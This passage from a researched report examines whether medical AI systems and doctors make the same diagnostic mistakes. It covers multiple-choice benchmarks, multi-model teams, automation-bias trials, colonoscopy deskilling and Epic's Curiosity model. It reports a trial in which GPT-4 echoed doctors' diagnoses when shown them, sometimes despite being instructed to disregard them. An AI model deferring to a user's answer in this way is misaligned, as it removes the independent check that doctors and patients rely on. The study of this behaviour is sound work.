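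To match the commercial results, Toups and colleagues usually needed 20–30% of the cases to be hard, with error rates on those cases two to five times the system's average. They call these values "quite extreme". In the example above, a system is 21 times as likely to fail on a hard case as on an easy one. Such a gap seems less extreme in medicine, where an early tumour can be far harder to see than an advanced one.

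A good match between this model and the data is also weak evidence that difficulty is the cause. Each dataset provides only the shares of cases with zero, one, two and three failures. These four shares must add up to 100% and agree with the systems' known error rates, so only two can vary freely. A model with two adjustable numbers will fit most such patterns.

Two other checks suggest that the difficulty of the images is part of the explanation. In one of the facial emotion datasets, ten people had labelled each picture. Systemic failures were more common when the labellers disagreed, but they also exceeded chance when all ten agreed. With the skin lesions, the two models' failures overlapped more than chance would predict on images that both dermatologists got wrong, and almost exactly as much as chance would predict on images that both got right. However, these groups of images were small,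 and Toups and colleagues warn against generalising from them.

"Hard" can also mean hard for systems built in a certain way. If every developer's training data lacks pictures of a disease on dark skin, such pictures will be hard for every model, though perhaps not for a doctor who has treated many of these patients. Toups and colleagues could not investigate this because the companies disclosed very little about how they built their systems.

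A health service needs to know why models make the same mistake before it can choose a remedy. If the models share a gap in their training data, a supplier with different data could help. If the photograph contains too little information, changing supplier won't help, and the patient needs another kind of test, such as a biopsy.

### Language models often choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used two public leaderboards that rank models by their answers to multiple-choice questions. One, run by the company Hugging Face, had results for 349 models on 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford University's Helm, had results for 71 models on 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

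When two models both answered a question on Helm incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have matched a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had nine wrong answers, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Every pair of models on that leaderboard matched more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm.

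When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if both were more accurate overall. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies would be expected to give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, rising to about 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate. Sharing a developer added only two points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added about seven points and sharing an underlying design about eight, while higher accuracy in both models added five. A hospital that buys the best model from each of two leading companies may therefore get less variety than it expects.

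As with H, the earlier measure of outcome homogenisation, a higher rate of agreement when both models are wrong does not necessarily mean more shared errors overall. If two mediocre models are both wrong on the same 15% of questions and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, they share a wrong answer on 9% of all questions. If two better models are both wrong on the same 5% and match in 74% of those cases, they share a wrong answer on 3.7%.

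The comparison with random choice also overstates how much the models have in common. One wrong answer is often more plausible than the others, as the paper acknowledges, so even unrelated models would tend to choose it.

Identical errors matter because comparing models' answers doesn't reveal them. The researchers showed this by using one model's answers to grade other models. This method overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than the grading model, because it counted shared mistakes as correct. A hospital that checks one company's model against another's could overestimate the accuracy of the model being checked for the same reason.

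Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an even higher average error correlation, 0.77, between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, three models from different companies, when they forecast world events across 568 questions. This figure is not comparable with the other error correlations in this section, because Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the actual outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast. With this method, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have an error correlation of 1, even if they worked independently.

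### Evidence from medical questions

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on whether language models fail on the same medical cases. The researchers tested 34 models from seven families, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek, on the same 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had labelled wrong answers as high-risk if they could lead to serious harm. Without reference material, the models answered 73.5% of the questions correctly on average and chose a high-risk answer to 12%.

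There were at least two questions that all 34 models got wrong, and on one of them, 33 models chose a high-risk answer. Fifteen of the 200 questions accounted for nearly half of the high-risk errors. A hospital that switched between these models would still have encountered many of the same dangerous mistakes.

Wind and colleagues also grouped models into teams of three that decided by majority vote. On average, all three members chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of the questions. If three models each erred independently on 20% of questions, all three would be wrong on only 0.8%.

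Combining models from different families did not clearly help. In a team of three Qwen models, all three chose the same wrong answer on 15 questions (7.5%), compared with 14 (7.0%) in a team of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models and 9 (4.5%) in a team of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models. These counts are small and the teams' members also differed in accuracy, so the differences may not be due to mixing families. On average, the four teams the researchers tested did slightly worse than each team's best member.

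Asking one model the same question up to 20 times and taking its most common answer changed average accuracy and the rate of high-risk errors by less than one percentage point.

Models can also share a source of information. In another test, Wind and colleagues gave every model the same passages from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. The accuracy of the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek team rose from 85.5% to 87%, but its rate of unanimous wrong answers also rose, from 7% to 9%. Across all four teams, that rate rose only from 5.9% to 6.5% on average, so this is only tentative evidence that products from unrelated suppliers could share errors if they all consult the same reference work.

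Results from medical exams are mixed. In *Performance of Large Language Models in the Non-English Context*, six models all missed the same 16 questions on a Chinese medical exam. They all gave the same wrong answer to only three of these, so comparing their answers would have raised doubts about the other 13. Each model also missed between 6 and 44 questions that the other five answered correctly. By contrast, *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports that different model families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions.

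Models from one developer can make many of the same mistakes. According to *Comparative performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on China’s National Medical Licensing Examination*, the two models each got about 1,000 questions wrong, including 715 that both missed.

*LiveMedBench* (2026), which scores written answers to medical cases, provides evidence against widespread shared failure, because each model's 100 worst cases overlapped little with those of other models. Exam questions may exaggerate how similar models' mistakes would be in practice, since a multiple-choice question may have one especially tempting wrong answer. Scores for written answers can vary for many reasons, such as leaving out a detail. But two low-scoring answers can differ in many minor ways and still miss the same diagnosis.

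### Six models in the emergency department

*Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 54 difficult emergency cases from a Chinese hospital. Each model answered every case three times, and two emergency doctors scored the answers. The failure rate ranged from 7.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1 to 30.4% for DeepSeek V3.1, so one DeepSeek model failed four times as often as another.

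Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1 had the same overall failure rate but did not fail equally often on each kind of case:

| Kind of case | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | 4 of 66 answers (6.1%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |
| Misleading first impression | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 5 of 72 (6.9%) |
| Harm caused by earlier treatment | 2 of 33 (6.1%) | 2 of 33 (6.1%) |
| Total | 13 of 171 (7.6%) | 13 of 171 (7.6%) |

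Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have different weaknesses and could complement each other. But the difference is only two answers in each of the first two rows, which could easily be chance. Totals by kind of case also cannot show whether the models failed on the same patients, because, as *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out, errors with the same label need not fall on the same cases. Hospitals therefore have to compare models case by case.

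One case shows how models from different companies can share a dangerous error. A 76-year-old man had slurred speech and weakness on one side, which suggested a stroke. The actual cause was a tear in the wall of his aorta, and his blood tests and the difference in blood pressure between his arms gave clues to it. Drugs that prevent or dissolve clots are a common treatment for stroke, but they can kill a patient with such a tear. Five of the six models tested gave dangerous advice at least once.

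However, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1 each gave dangerous advice in only one of their three attempts. Across the study, 34 combinations of model and case produced at least one dangerous answer, and only three of these did so in all three attempts. A model that varies this much will not give every hospital that uses it the same wrong answer. Asking it again may reveal the problem, but only if someone compares the answers and recognises which is right.

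Liu and colleagues also estimated where the variation in scores came from. Differences between cases that affected all the models accounted for 17.9% of it, and differences in how individual models handled particular cases accounted for another 6.9%. The remaining 75.2% was variation between repeated answers. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.18 between two models' scores on a case, compared with about 0.25 between two answers from the same model. On these cases, a second answer was only slightly more independent if it came from a different model. Both correlations are low, partly because doctors' scoring adds some randomness.

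### Getting several models to work together

In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether mixing models from different companies improves diagnosis. Three models acted as doctors and discussed a case, while a fourth led the discussion and produced a final list of possible diagnoses. In the mixed team, the doctors were OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the single-company teams, all three doctors were copies of one model.

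On 498 rare-disease cases, the mixed team's ten suggestions included the right diagnosis 61% of the time. The rate was 57% for the best single-company team and 56% for the best model working alone. Three copies of Gemini scored 52%, compared with 56% for one copy, perhaps because they reinforced one another's mistakes.

The advantage was sometimes smaller. On 165 complex cases from medical journals, the mixed team's first choice was right 60 times, compared with 59 for the team of o4-mini models. On the rare diseases, o4-mini had also judged the answers. With a different scoring method, the mixed team's lead over the best single-company team fell from about four percentage points to less than two.

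The published results for the 40 cases in one of the rare-disease collections are detailed enough to work out how many each pair of single-company teams missed.

| Teams compared | Missed by the first | Missed by the second | Missed by both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini and Gemini | 26 | 21 | 14 | 13.7 |
| o4-mini and Claude | 26 | 17 | 10 | 11.1 |
| Gemini and Claude | 21 | 17 | 16 | 8.9 |

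The Claude and Gemini models come from different companies, but the Gemini team missed 16 of the 17 cases that the Claude team missed. Consulting the Gemini team after the Claude team would have added almost nothing. Although the o4-mini team was the least accurate of the three, it caught 7 of those 17 cases, and its misses were almost independent of the other two teams'. Forty cases are too few to predict how these models would compare elsewhere, but they show that models from different companies do not always make independent mistakes.

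Discussion can also lead the team to drop one model's correct diagnosis when the other two models are wrong, which Yuan and colleagues call the consensus trap. In 7% to 14% of all cases in the other collections, the best single model or single-company team found the diagnosis but the mixed team missed it. The mixed team gained more cases than it lost, but some of the losses were avoidable. Yuan and colleagues recommend warning the user when the models strongly disagree and leaving the final decision to a doctor. They also note that long discussions are poorly suited to urgent decisions.

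This may help explain why the mixed team did better than the voting teams in Wind and colleagues' study. A correct minority always loses a vote, but it might persuade the others in a discussion. The tasks also differed, and a list of ten diagnoses has room for suggestions from all three models.

### What buying from several suppliers can achieve

When hospitals buy from different suppliers, each patient still usually gets an answer from only one model, so the hospitals do not automatically get the benefits of using several models together. Some of the models they buy will also be worse than the best one available.

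The commercial systems' results on the takeaway reviews illustrate the trade-off. The three systems had error rates of 11.0%, 15.1% and 18.1%. If these were rates of misdiagnosis and every hospital used the best system, 11% of patients would be misdiagnosed and could not get a correct diagnosis at any other hospital. If the hospitals were divided equally among the three systems, 14.7% of patients would be misdiagnosed at first, but only 6.5% would be misdiagnosed by all three. Using three suppliers would therefore cause 3.7 more initial errors per 100 patients, but 4.5 more patients per 100 could get a correct diagnosis somewhere.

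Whether this is an improvement depends on how many patients with a wrong diagnosis get another opinion, and most have no reason to suspect they need one. A hospital could instead run two models on every patient and have a doctor review each disagreement, which would catch many more errors but create more work. It would still miss cases where both models gave the same wrong answer.

Using several suppliers protects more reliably against faults in one company's product, such as a bad update or an outage, than against mistakes that the models share. Even if two models usually struggle with the same patients, a software error at one company need not affect the other. For example, the coding fault in SystmOne's QRISK2 calculator did not affect practices that used the same formula in other software.

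Buyers may not be able to tell which products are related. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found no publicly stated connection between the two. Developers often train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a process called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) found that models distilled from the same source shared more weaknesses than the models they started from did. The tests used inputs designed to cause errors, so the results do not show how often such models would misdiagnose the same patients.

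A hospital can test whether two models make the same mistakes without knowing how the suppliers built them. It could run both models on the records of 200 past patients with a confirmed diagnosis of a particular disease. If each model misses about 20 of these patients, they would miss about two of the same patients if their errors were independent, and about 11 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. The hospital would need to repeat the test for each important disease, since two models can make nearly independent errors on one disease and almost identical errors on another. It would also need to repeat the test after every major update.

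## When doctors are given wrong advice by a model

Official guidance on medical AI consistently calls for human oversight, but *Complementary Vulnerabilities* notes that the guidance rarely explains how a hospital can tell whether the oversight works. Trials suggest that doctors stop some of a model's errors but let many others through. One reason is automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. If doctors at many hospitals consult the same model, automation bias can also make their mistakes more alike.

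### A trial with planted errors

Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in a randomised trial. They posted the study as a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and published it in NEJM AI in 2026. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, which covered how to evaluate a model's answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources.

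Half of the doctors received ChatGPT's original, error-free advice. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three other doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Difference | Difference after statistical adjustment |
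|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

Some accounts of the trial report a loss of 14 to 18 points, based on the two adjusted differences. Others compare the unadjusted reasoning scores of 84.9% and 73.3%. The preprint's 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 8.3 to 19.7 points for the reasoning score and 10.0 to 26.6 points for the first-choice diagnosis.

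These averages appear to cover all six cases, so they probably understate the effect of wrong advice. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the doctors' first choice was right in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. If the 30% who did not consult ChatGPT also did as well as the control group, those who did consult it were right about half the time.

However, every doctor in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how well they would have done without it. The control group probably benefited from good advice on the same three cases, so part of the gap between the groups reflects help the other group didn't get rather than harm from the planted errors. The proportion of wrong advice was also far higher than a hospital would tolerate. Doctors who notice several errors in an hour may become suspicious, but they have little reason to check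 a model that is nearly always right.

### How wrong advice makes doctors' errors alike

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that used such a record of good advice to win doctors' trust. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

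The last two columns of this table are calculations from the study's results. They give the chance that two radiologists with the same level of experience would both rate a mammogram wrongly, assuming they had nothing in common except the suggestion.

| Experience | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Both wrong after a right suggestion | Both wrong after a wrong suggestion |
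|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 4% | 64% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 3% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 3% | 30% |

Even a very experienced radiologist at another hospital is therefore a poor second opinion if the first radiologist saw the same wrong suggestion.

The size of the effect in practice is uncertain because the AI product was simulated and nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong. But doctors in other experiments have also followed bad advice. In a study led by Jabbour, systematically biased predictions from an imaging model reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Accuracy was 63.9% when the predictions came with explanations, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Explanations may therefore do little to help doctors notice a model's mistakes.

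Evidence from a trial with real patients is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without chatbot support. A classifier could not tell the two sets of notes apart much better than chance, and they did not differ significantly in the history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. Copying the chatbot's text should have produced some difference. But this analysis did not test how the doctors would have responded to a dangerous error, and the notes would also look the same if the doctors and the chatbot usually agreed.

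### When the model copies the doctor

Doctors can also influence the model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues studied 70 US doctors who worked through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group read the model's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, then pasted the case and their answers into the system for a second opinion.

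The researchers later examined 58 of these cases, 29 from each group. The model's list of possible diagnoses included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases (14 of 29) when it went second, compared with 3% (1 of 29) when it went first. Its recommended next steps included all of the doctor's in 52% of cases when it went second, compared with 24% when it went first. The doctor's answer sometimes influenced the model even when the model was instructed to disregard it.

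A model is less useful as a second opinion if seeing the doctor's diagnosis makes it more likely to agree with the doctor. Suppose a doctor misses 10 diagnoses, and the model would catch 8 of them from the patients' notes alone. If seeing the doctor's answer leads it to agree in half of those 8 cases, it catches only 4. The doctor may also become more confident, because the model's agreement looks like independent confirmation.

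Everett and colleagues did not report how often the repeated diagnoses were wrong. The model listed five diagnoses and the doctor listed three, so the model could repeat all three and still add the right one. The second opinions helped overall. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% after consulting the model. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

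Doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 85% overall, compared with 82% for those who saw it second, but the difference was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the first group did 8.9 points better. This is consistent with doctors being influenced by a model that is usually right, as this one was, scoring 87% by itself. If a model were wrong about a particular disease, the same influence would do harm.

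Whether the doctor or the model answers first also affects how far mistakes spread. If the model answers first, its error can reach every hospital that uses it. If it answers second and repeats the doctor's diagnosis, the errors are the doctor's own and differ between hospitals, but the model no longer catches them. A hospital can avoid both problems by having the doctor record a diagnosis before seeing the model's, and by giving the model the case without the doctor's diagnosis.

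### How different are doctors' and models' mistakes?

Keeping the two opinions separate is worthwhile only if doctors and models tend to miss different cases. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared them on 2,133 written cases from an online platform for medical professionals. Doctors with different levels of experience had supplied 40,762 sets of diagnoses. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each gave their five most likely diagnoses for the same cases.

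The models' lists omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual doctor had found it in 30% to 38% of those cases. Doctors missed the diagnosis in 49% of all cases, and the models found it in 31% to 51% of the cases doctors missed.

These figures suggest that, with the model that missed 34% of cases, about 24% of cases were missed by both the doctor and the model, compared with 17% if their errors had been independent. This is an error correlation of about 0.3, and the correlation is nearly the same for the model that missed 54%. The two dermatologists who examined photographs of skin lesions had a correlation of about 0.5, so by this rough comparison a model could be a more independent second reader than another doctor.

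Models' answers also matched one another more than they matched doctors' answers, and the difference was especially large when both answers were wrong. In a health service where several hospitals already use similar models, adding a doctor may therefore bring a wider range of diagnoses than adding another model. Groups of doctors did better than single doctors, and when a model missed the diagnosis, the combined answers of five doctors included it in 55% to 65% of cases.

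Zöller and colleagues combined the lists with a formula that gave more weight to the more accurate sources. Adding one doctor's answer improved every model's results, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average doctor. But the doctors had never seen the models' answers, so automation bias could not affect them. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, a meta-analysis of doctors and language models working together found that the teams did not reliably do better than the better member working alone.

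The benefit for ordinary patients is probably smaller than the study found. Editors had chosen the cases partly for their educational value, so straightforward illnesses were rare and there were more errors to correct. Doctors could also give as few as one diagnosis, while the models always gave five. Newer models miss fewer diagnoses than those of 2023 and 2024, but it is unclear whether doctors would catch the ones they still miss.

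### Auditing a doctor and a model together

A hospital could measure this overlap before it starts using a model. In the audit that *Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes, doctors first diagnose a set of cases without help. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and compares both answers with a confirmed diagnosis. The paper gives an invented example with 1,000 cases:

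| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 845 | 60 |
| Doctor wrong | 80 | 15 |

The doctors are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases (9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71%). Both are actually wrong in 15 cases (1.5%), 2.1 times as many.

The correlation between the doctors' errors and the model's is only about 0.1. The model is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the doctors get wrong, compared with about 88 if the errors were independent. How the doctors respond to the model could easily matter more than this difference of about eight cases, because they are right in 60 cases where the model is wrong, and automation bias could lead them to accept its wrong answer in some of these.

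The paper suggests rejecting a model if the rate of shared errors is more than, for example, 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors. In this example the limit would be about 0.86%. Because chance affects any sample, the hospital should accept the model only if the whole confidence interval for the rate is below the limit.

An audit of 1,000 cases is too small to show that a doctor and a model share errors in fewer than 0.86% of cases. If their errors were independent, they would share about 7 on average, but the top of the confidence interval would fall below 0.86% only if the audit found no more than 2. That would happen only 3% of the time, so a pair that should pass would nearly always fail. With 20,000 cases, the pair would share about 143 errors on average and could pass with up to about 145, so it would pass 60% of the time.

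A small audit can still expose a bad match. In the invented example, the confidence interval for shared errors is 0.9% to 2.5%, entirely above the limit. But 1,000 cases are too few for the hospital to show that a match is good. Few hospitals could confirm the right diagnosis in 20,000 cases, let alone repeat the work after each update. Hospitals with the same model could pool their cases, but that would hide differences between their doctors and patients.

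The limit of 1.2 may also be too strict. Hard cases alone can push the ratio for two unrelated readers above it, as in the earlier example, where the ratio was 1.64. The number of dangerous errors that both the doctor and the model miss matters more to patients than this ratio, and the paper recommends a separate, tighter limit for cases where an error could cause serious harm. Such cases are rare, which makes the sample size problem worse. If 1% of cases involve serious harm, an audit of 1,000 would include only about 10.

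An audit of past cases can measure only how many errors the model could catch, so the paper recommends a second audit with doctors who are using the model. When the doctor and the model disagree, the paper advises sending the case to another doctor who has not seen the model's answer.

### Whether doctors lose their own skills

Doctors who use a model may lose skills they would need if a fault forced their hospital to switch it off. Evidence on whether this happens comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and an AI system can mark possible polyps on the screen. A doctor's performance is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

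Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction. The share that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At the later rate, the doctors would have missed adenomas in about six more patients in every 100.

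Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to depend on the system and were less attentive without it. But the detection rate in the later examinations that did use AI was only 25.3%, also lower than before the system arrived. Lost skill could explain this only if the AI failed to make up for it, so something else may have changed as well.

A change in the patients may explain the fall. After the system arrived, they were slightly younger and more of them were men. The researchers still found a fall after adjusting for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers other differences likely. Zhou also notes that the study had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, so there is no sign that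 the doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss of skill in a later trial in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

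| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly after AI. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is still wide enough to include a fall of about five percentage points, close to the fall seen in Poland. The Norwegian trial also left out the smallest polyps, which a less attentive doctor may be most likely to miss.

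Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after a while without AI. But in an emergency, the first days matter most. The third phase of the Norwegian trial lasted for months, so a brief drop at the start might not show up in the average.

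Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that there is no established way to prevent such a loss. Regular work without AI may not be enough, because the Polish doctors had many days without it and their detection rate still fell.

### Doctors under emergency workload

None of these trials tested doctors under the workload of an epidemic. The doctors in Qazi's trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. Those in Everett's spent 10 to 12 minutes, and the researchers had told them to put quality before speed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks, which leave out the interruptions and incomplete information of a real ward.

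Automation bias is likely to be worse when doctors are busy, because checking advice takes time. The protocol for Qazi's trial, *Trust or Verify?*, says that increasing cognitive demands may affect decisions in real clinics. The trial could not measure this because all the doctors had the same time limit. An editorial published with Jabbour's study predicted that time pressure would make errors from automation bias worse.

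The Polish study comes closest to a test. Colonoscopies in its data rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that tiredness or lack of time might explain the lower detection rate. But the study counted only diagnostic examinations, and most of the increase came after Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme, which let the centres see more patients from the waiting list. The doctors may have been doing diagnostic examinations in place of screening ones and been no busier overall.

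Experience may matter as much as time. In Dratsch's experiment, when the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right only a fifth of the time, and the most experienced nearly half the time. When a disease is new, even senior doctors have seen few cases of it, so they may be almost as easily misled as beginners.

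## How close medicine is to relying on a few models

In late 2026, a few companies supply much of the software that American doctors and patients consult for medical advice, but no single foundation model diagnoses patients in most US hospitals. American medicine relies most heavily on shared record software. Many doctors also consult one assistant, OpenEvidence, and millions of patients ask ChatGPT. Epic, the company behind the sepsis alarm, plans to update its record software in March 2027 with a foundation model that forecasts patients' health.

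### Note-taking, billing and diagnosis

Epic had 43.7% of the US market for acute-care hospital records in 2025, according to TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*. Its share of hospital beds was 56.9%, which suggests that its customers tend to be large hospitals. The University of Michigan puts Epic's share of hospitals at 56%, which is closer to this share of beds.

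In March 2026 Epic said that more than 85% of its customers used its AI in some capacity, as TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion* reported. That figure counts any use, not only diagnosis. Epic's main AI tools draft doctors' notes (Art), help with billing (Penny) and answer patients' questions (Emmie). The products closest to diagnosis are much less widely used, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

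| Epic product | What it does | Reach by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI feature | Includes note-taking and billing | Over 85% of customers |
| Record summaries | Summarise a patient's history for staff | Over 300 organisations |
| Best Care Choices | Compares a patient with similar past patients | Nearly 60 organisations |
| Curiosity | Simulates a patient's future health | 20 organisations validating it |

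Administrative tools can still affect diagnosis. If a summary leaves out an old scan result, a doctor who relies on it may miss a cancer. Another Epic tool reads chest X-ray reports for unexpected findings and can book the follow-up appointment. A fault in either tool could delay diagnoses at hundreds of hospitals that would not say they use AI for diagnosis.

### How Curiosity simulates a patient's future

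Epic first called its foundation model Comet and later renamed it Curiosity. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which Epic built with researchers from Microsoft and Yale. The model uses the coded events in a patient's record, such as diagnoses, test results, drug orders and hospital visits, but not doctors' notes or scans.

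The software turns each event into one or more tokens, the units that language models use for pieces of text. A short stretch of a record might contain tokens for the start of an emergency visit, a complaint of chest pain, a blood test result in the highest tenth, the end of the visit, and a gap of three to six months. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, as a language model predicts the next word.

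To make a forecast, Curiosity takes a patient's record and generates possible future events one at a time until the simulated timeline covers the period of interest. The model repeats this many times, with different random choices. If 9 of 60 timelines include a return to hospital within 30 days, the estimated risk is 15%.

Chance affects the estimates most when the event is rare. A patient with a 1% risk of a disease has a 55% chance of getting an estimate of zero from 60 simulated timelines, even if the model is perfectly accurate (0.99⁶⁰ = 0.55). Two hospitals could get different estimates from the same record. Running more simulations makes the estimates more alike, but both hospitals still share any error in what the model has learned. *Healthcare hasn’t reached its ‘MedGPT moment’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes Stanford researchers warning that frequencies in simulated timelines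 are not necessarily real-world probabilities, and that treating them as such could lead to unsafe decisions.

The training data came from Cosmos, Epic's collection of anonymised records. In August 2025 it covered more than 300 million patients from 310 health systems in the United States, Canada, Lebanon and Saudi Arabia. Waxler and colleagues selected 118 million adults with reasonably regular visits and kept a tenth for testing. They based Curiosity on the design of Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but trained it from scratch, so it cannot have inherited anything Qwen2 learned from its data.

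### Results on 78 tasks

Waxler and colleagues tested Curiosity on 78 tasks, including predicting diseases, test results and the length of hospital stays. For comparison, they trained separate models for individual tasks. Curiosity received no extra training for any of them, yet Epic reports that it did better than the single-purpose models on a majority. The results varied by type of task:

| Task | Largest version of Curiosity against the best single-purpose model |
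|---|---|
| Return to hospital within 30 days | AUC of 0.770 against 0.717 |
| Sudden worsening of a chronic disease | Higher AUC on 4 of 5 tasks |
| Outcomes for patients with high blood pressure | Equal or higher AUC on 6 of 10 tasks |
| First diagnosis of a disease within two years | Higher AUC on 1 of 6 tasks |
| Heart disease and stroke in patients with high cholesterol | Lower AUC on every task |

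Waxler and colleagues could not explain the poor results for patients with high cholesterol. On first diagnoses, Curiosity did better on all six tasks by another measure, which gives more weight to how many of the flagged patients go on to develop the disease. A hospital that replaced all its single-purpose models with Curiosity might therefore get predictions that are better on average but worse for some patients.

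Replacing many models with one also concentrates risk within a hospital. If Curiosity predicts stroke, readmission and kidney disease from the same simulated timelines, an error in how it processes one diagnosis code could distort all three predictions. With a separate model for each, a fault in one need not affect the others.

The test closest to diagnosis used patients who were later diagnosed with one of nine diseases of the liver, pancreas or bile ducts, or one of nine rheumatic diseases. For most of these diseases, Curiosity had given over half of the patients at least a 10% risk of the correct disease by the start of the visit at which they were diagnosed. But it also gave most of the rheumatic patients at least a 10% risk of osteoarthritis, whichever disease they had. Waxler and colleagues did not establish whether Curiosity detected diseases before doctors suspected them or inferred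 them from the tests doctors were already ordering, as the Epic Sepsis Model partly did.

*Post-ED Trajectory Prediction in Abdominal Pain with a Generative Medical Event Model* found a larger advantage for Curiosity in 3,000 patients whom emergency departments had sent home with abdominal pain. Its AUC for predicting which of them would return and be admitted within 30 days was 0.83, compared with 0.70 for a conventional model.

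These patients also came from Cosmos, and their 2022 visits fell within the years covered by the training data. Waxler and colleagues likewise chose their test patients at random from the same years as the training patients. Neither study is an external validation or shows how well Curiosity would perform under dataset shift. Epic's older prediction tools did worse on average in outside tests than in the company's own, according to a review of 22 studies described in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic replied that most of those studies had tested first-generation models.

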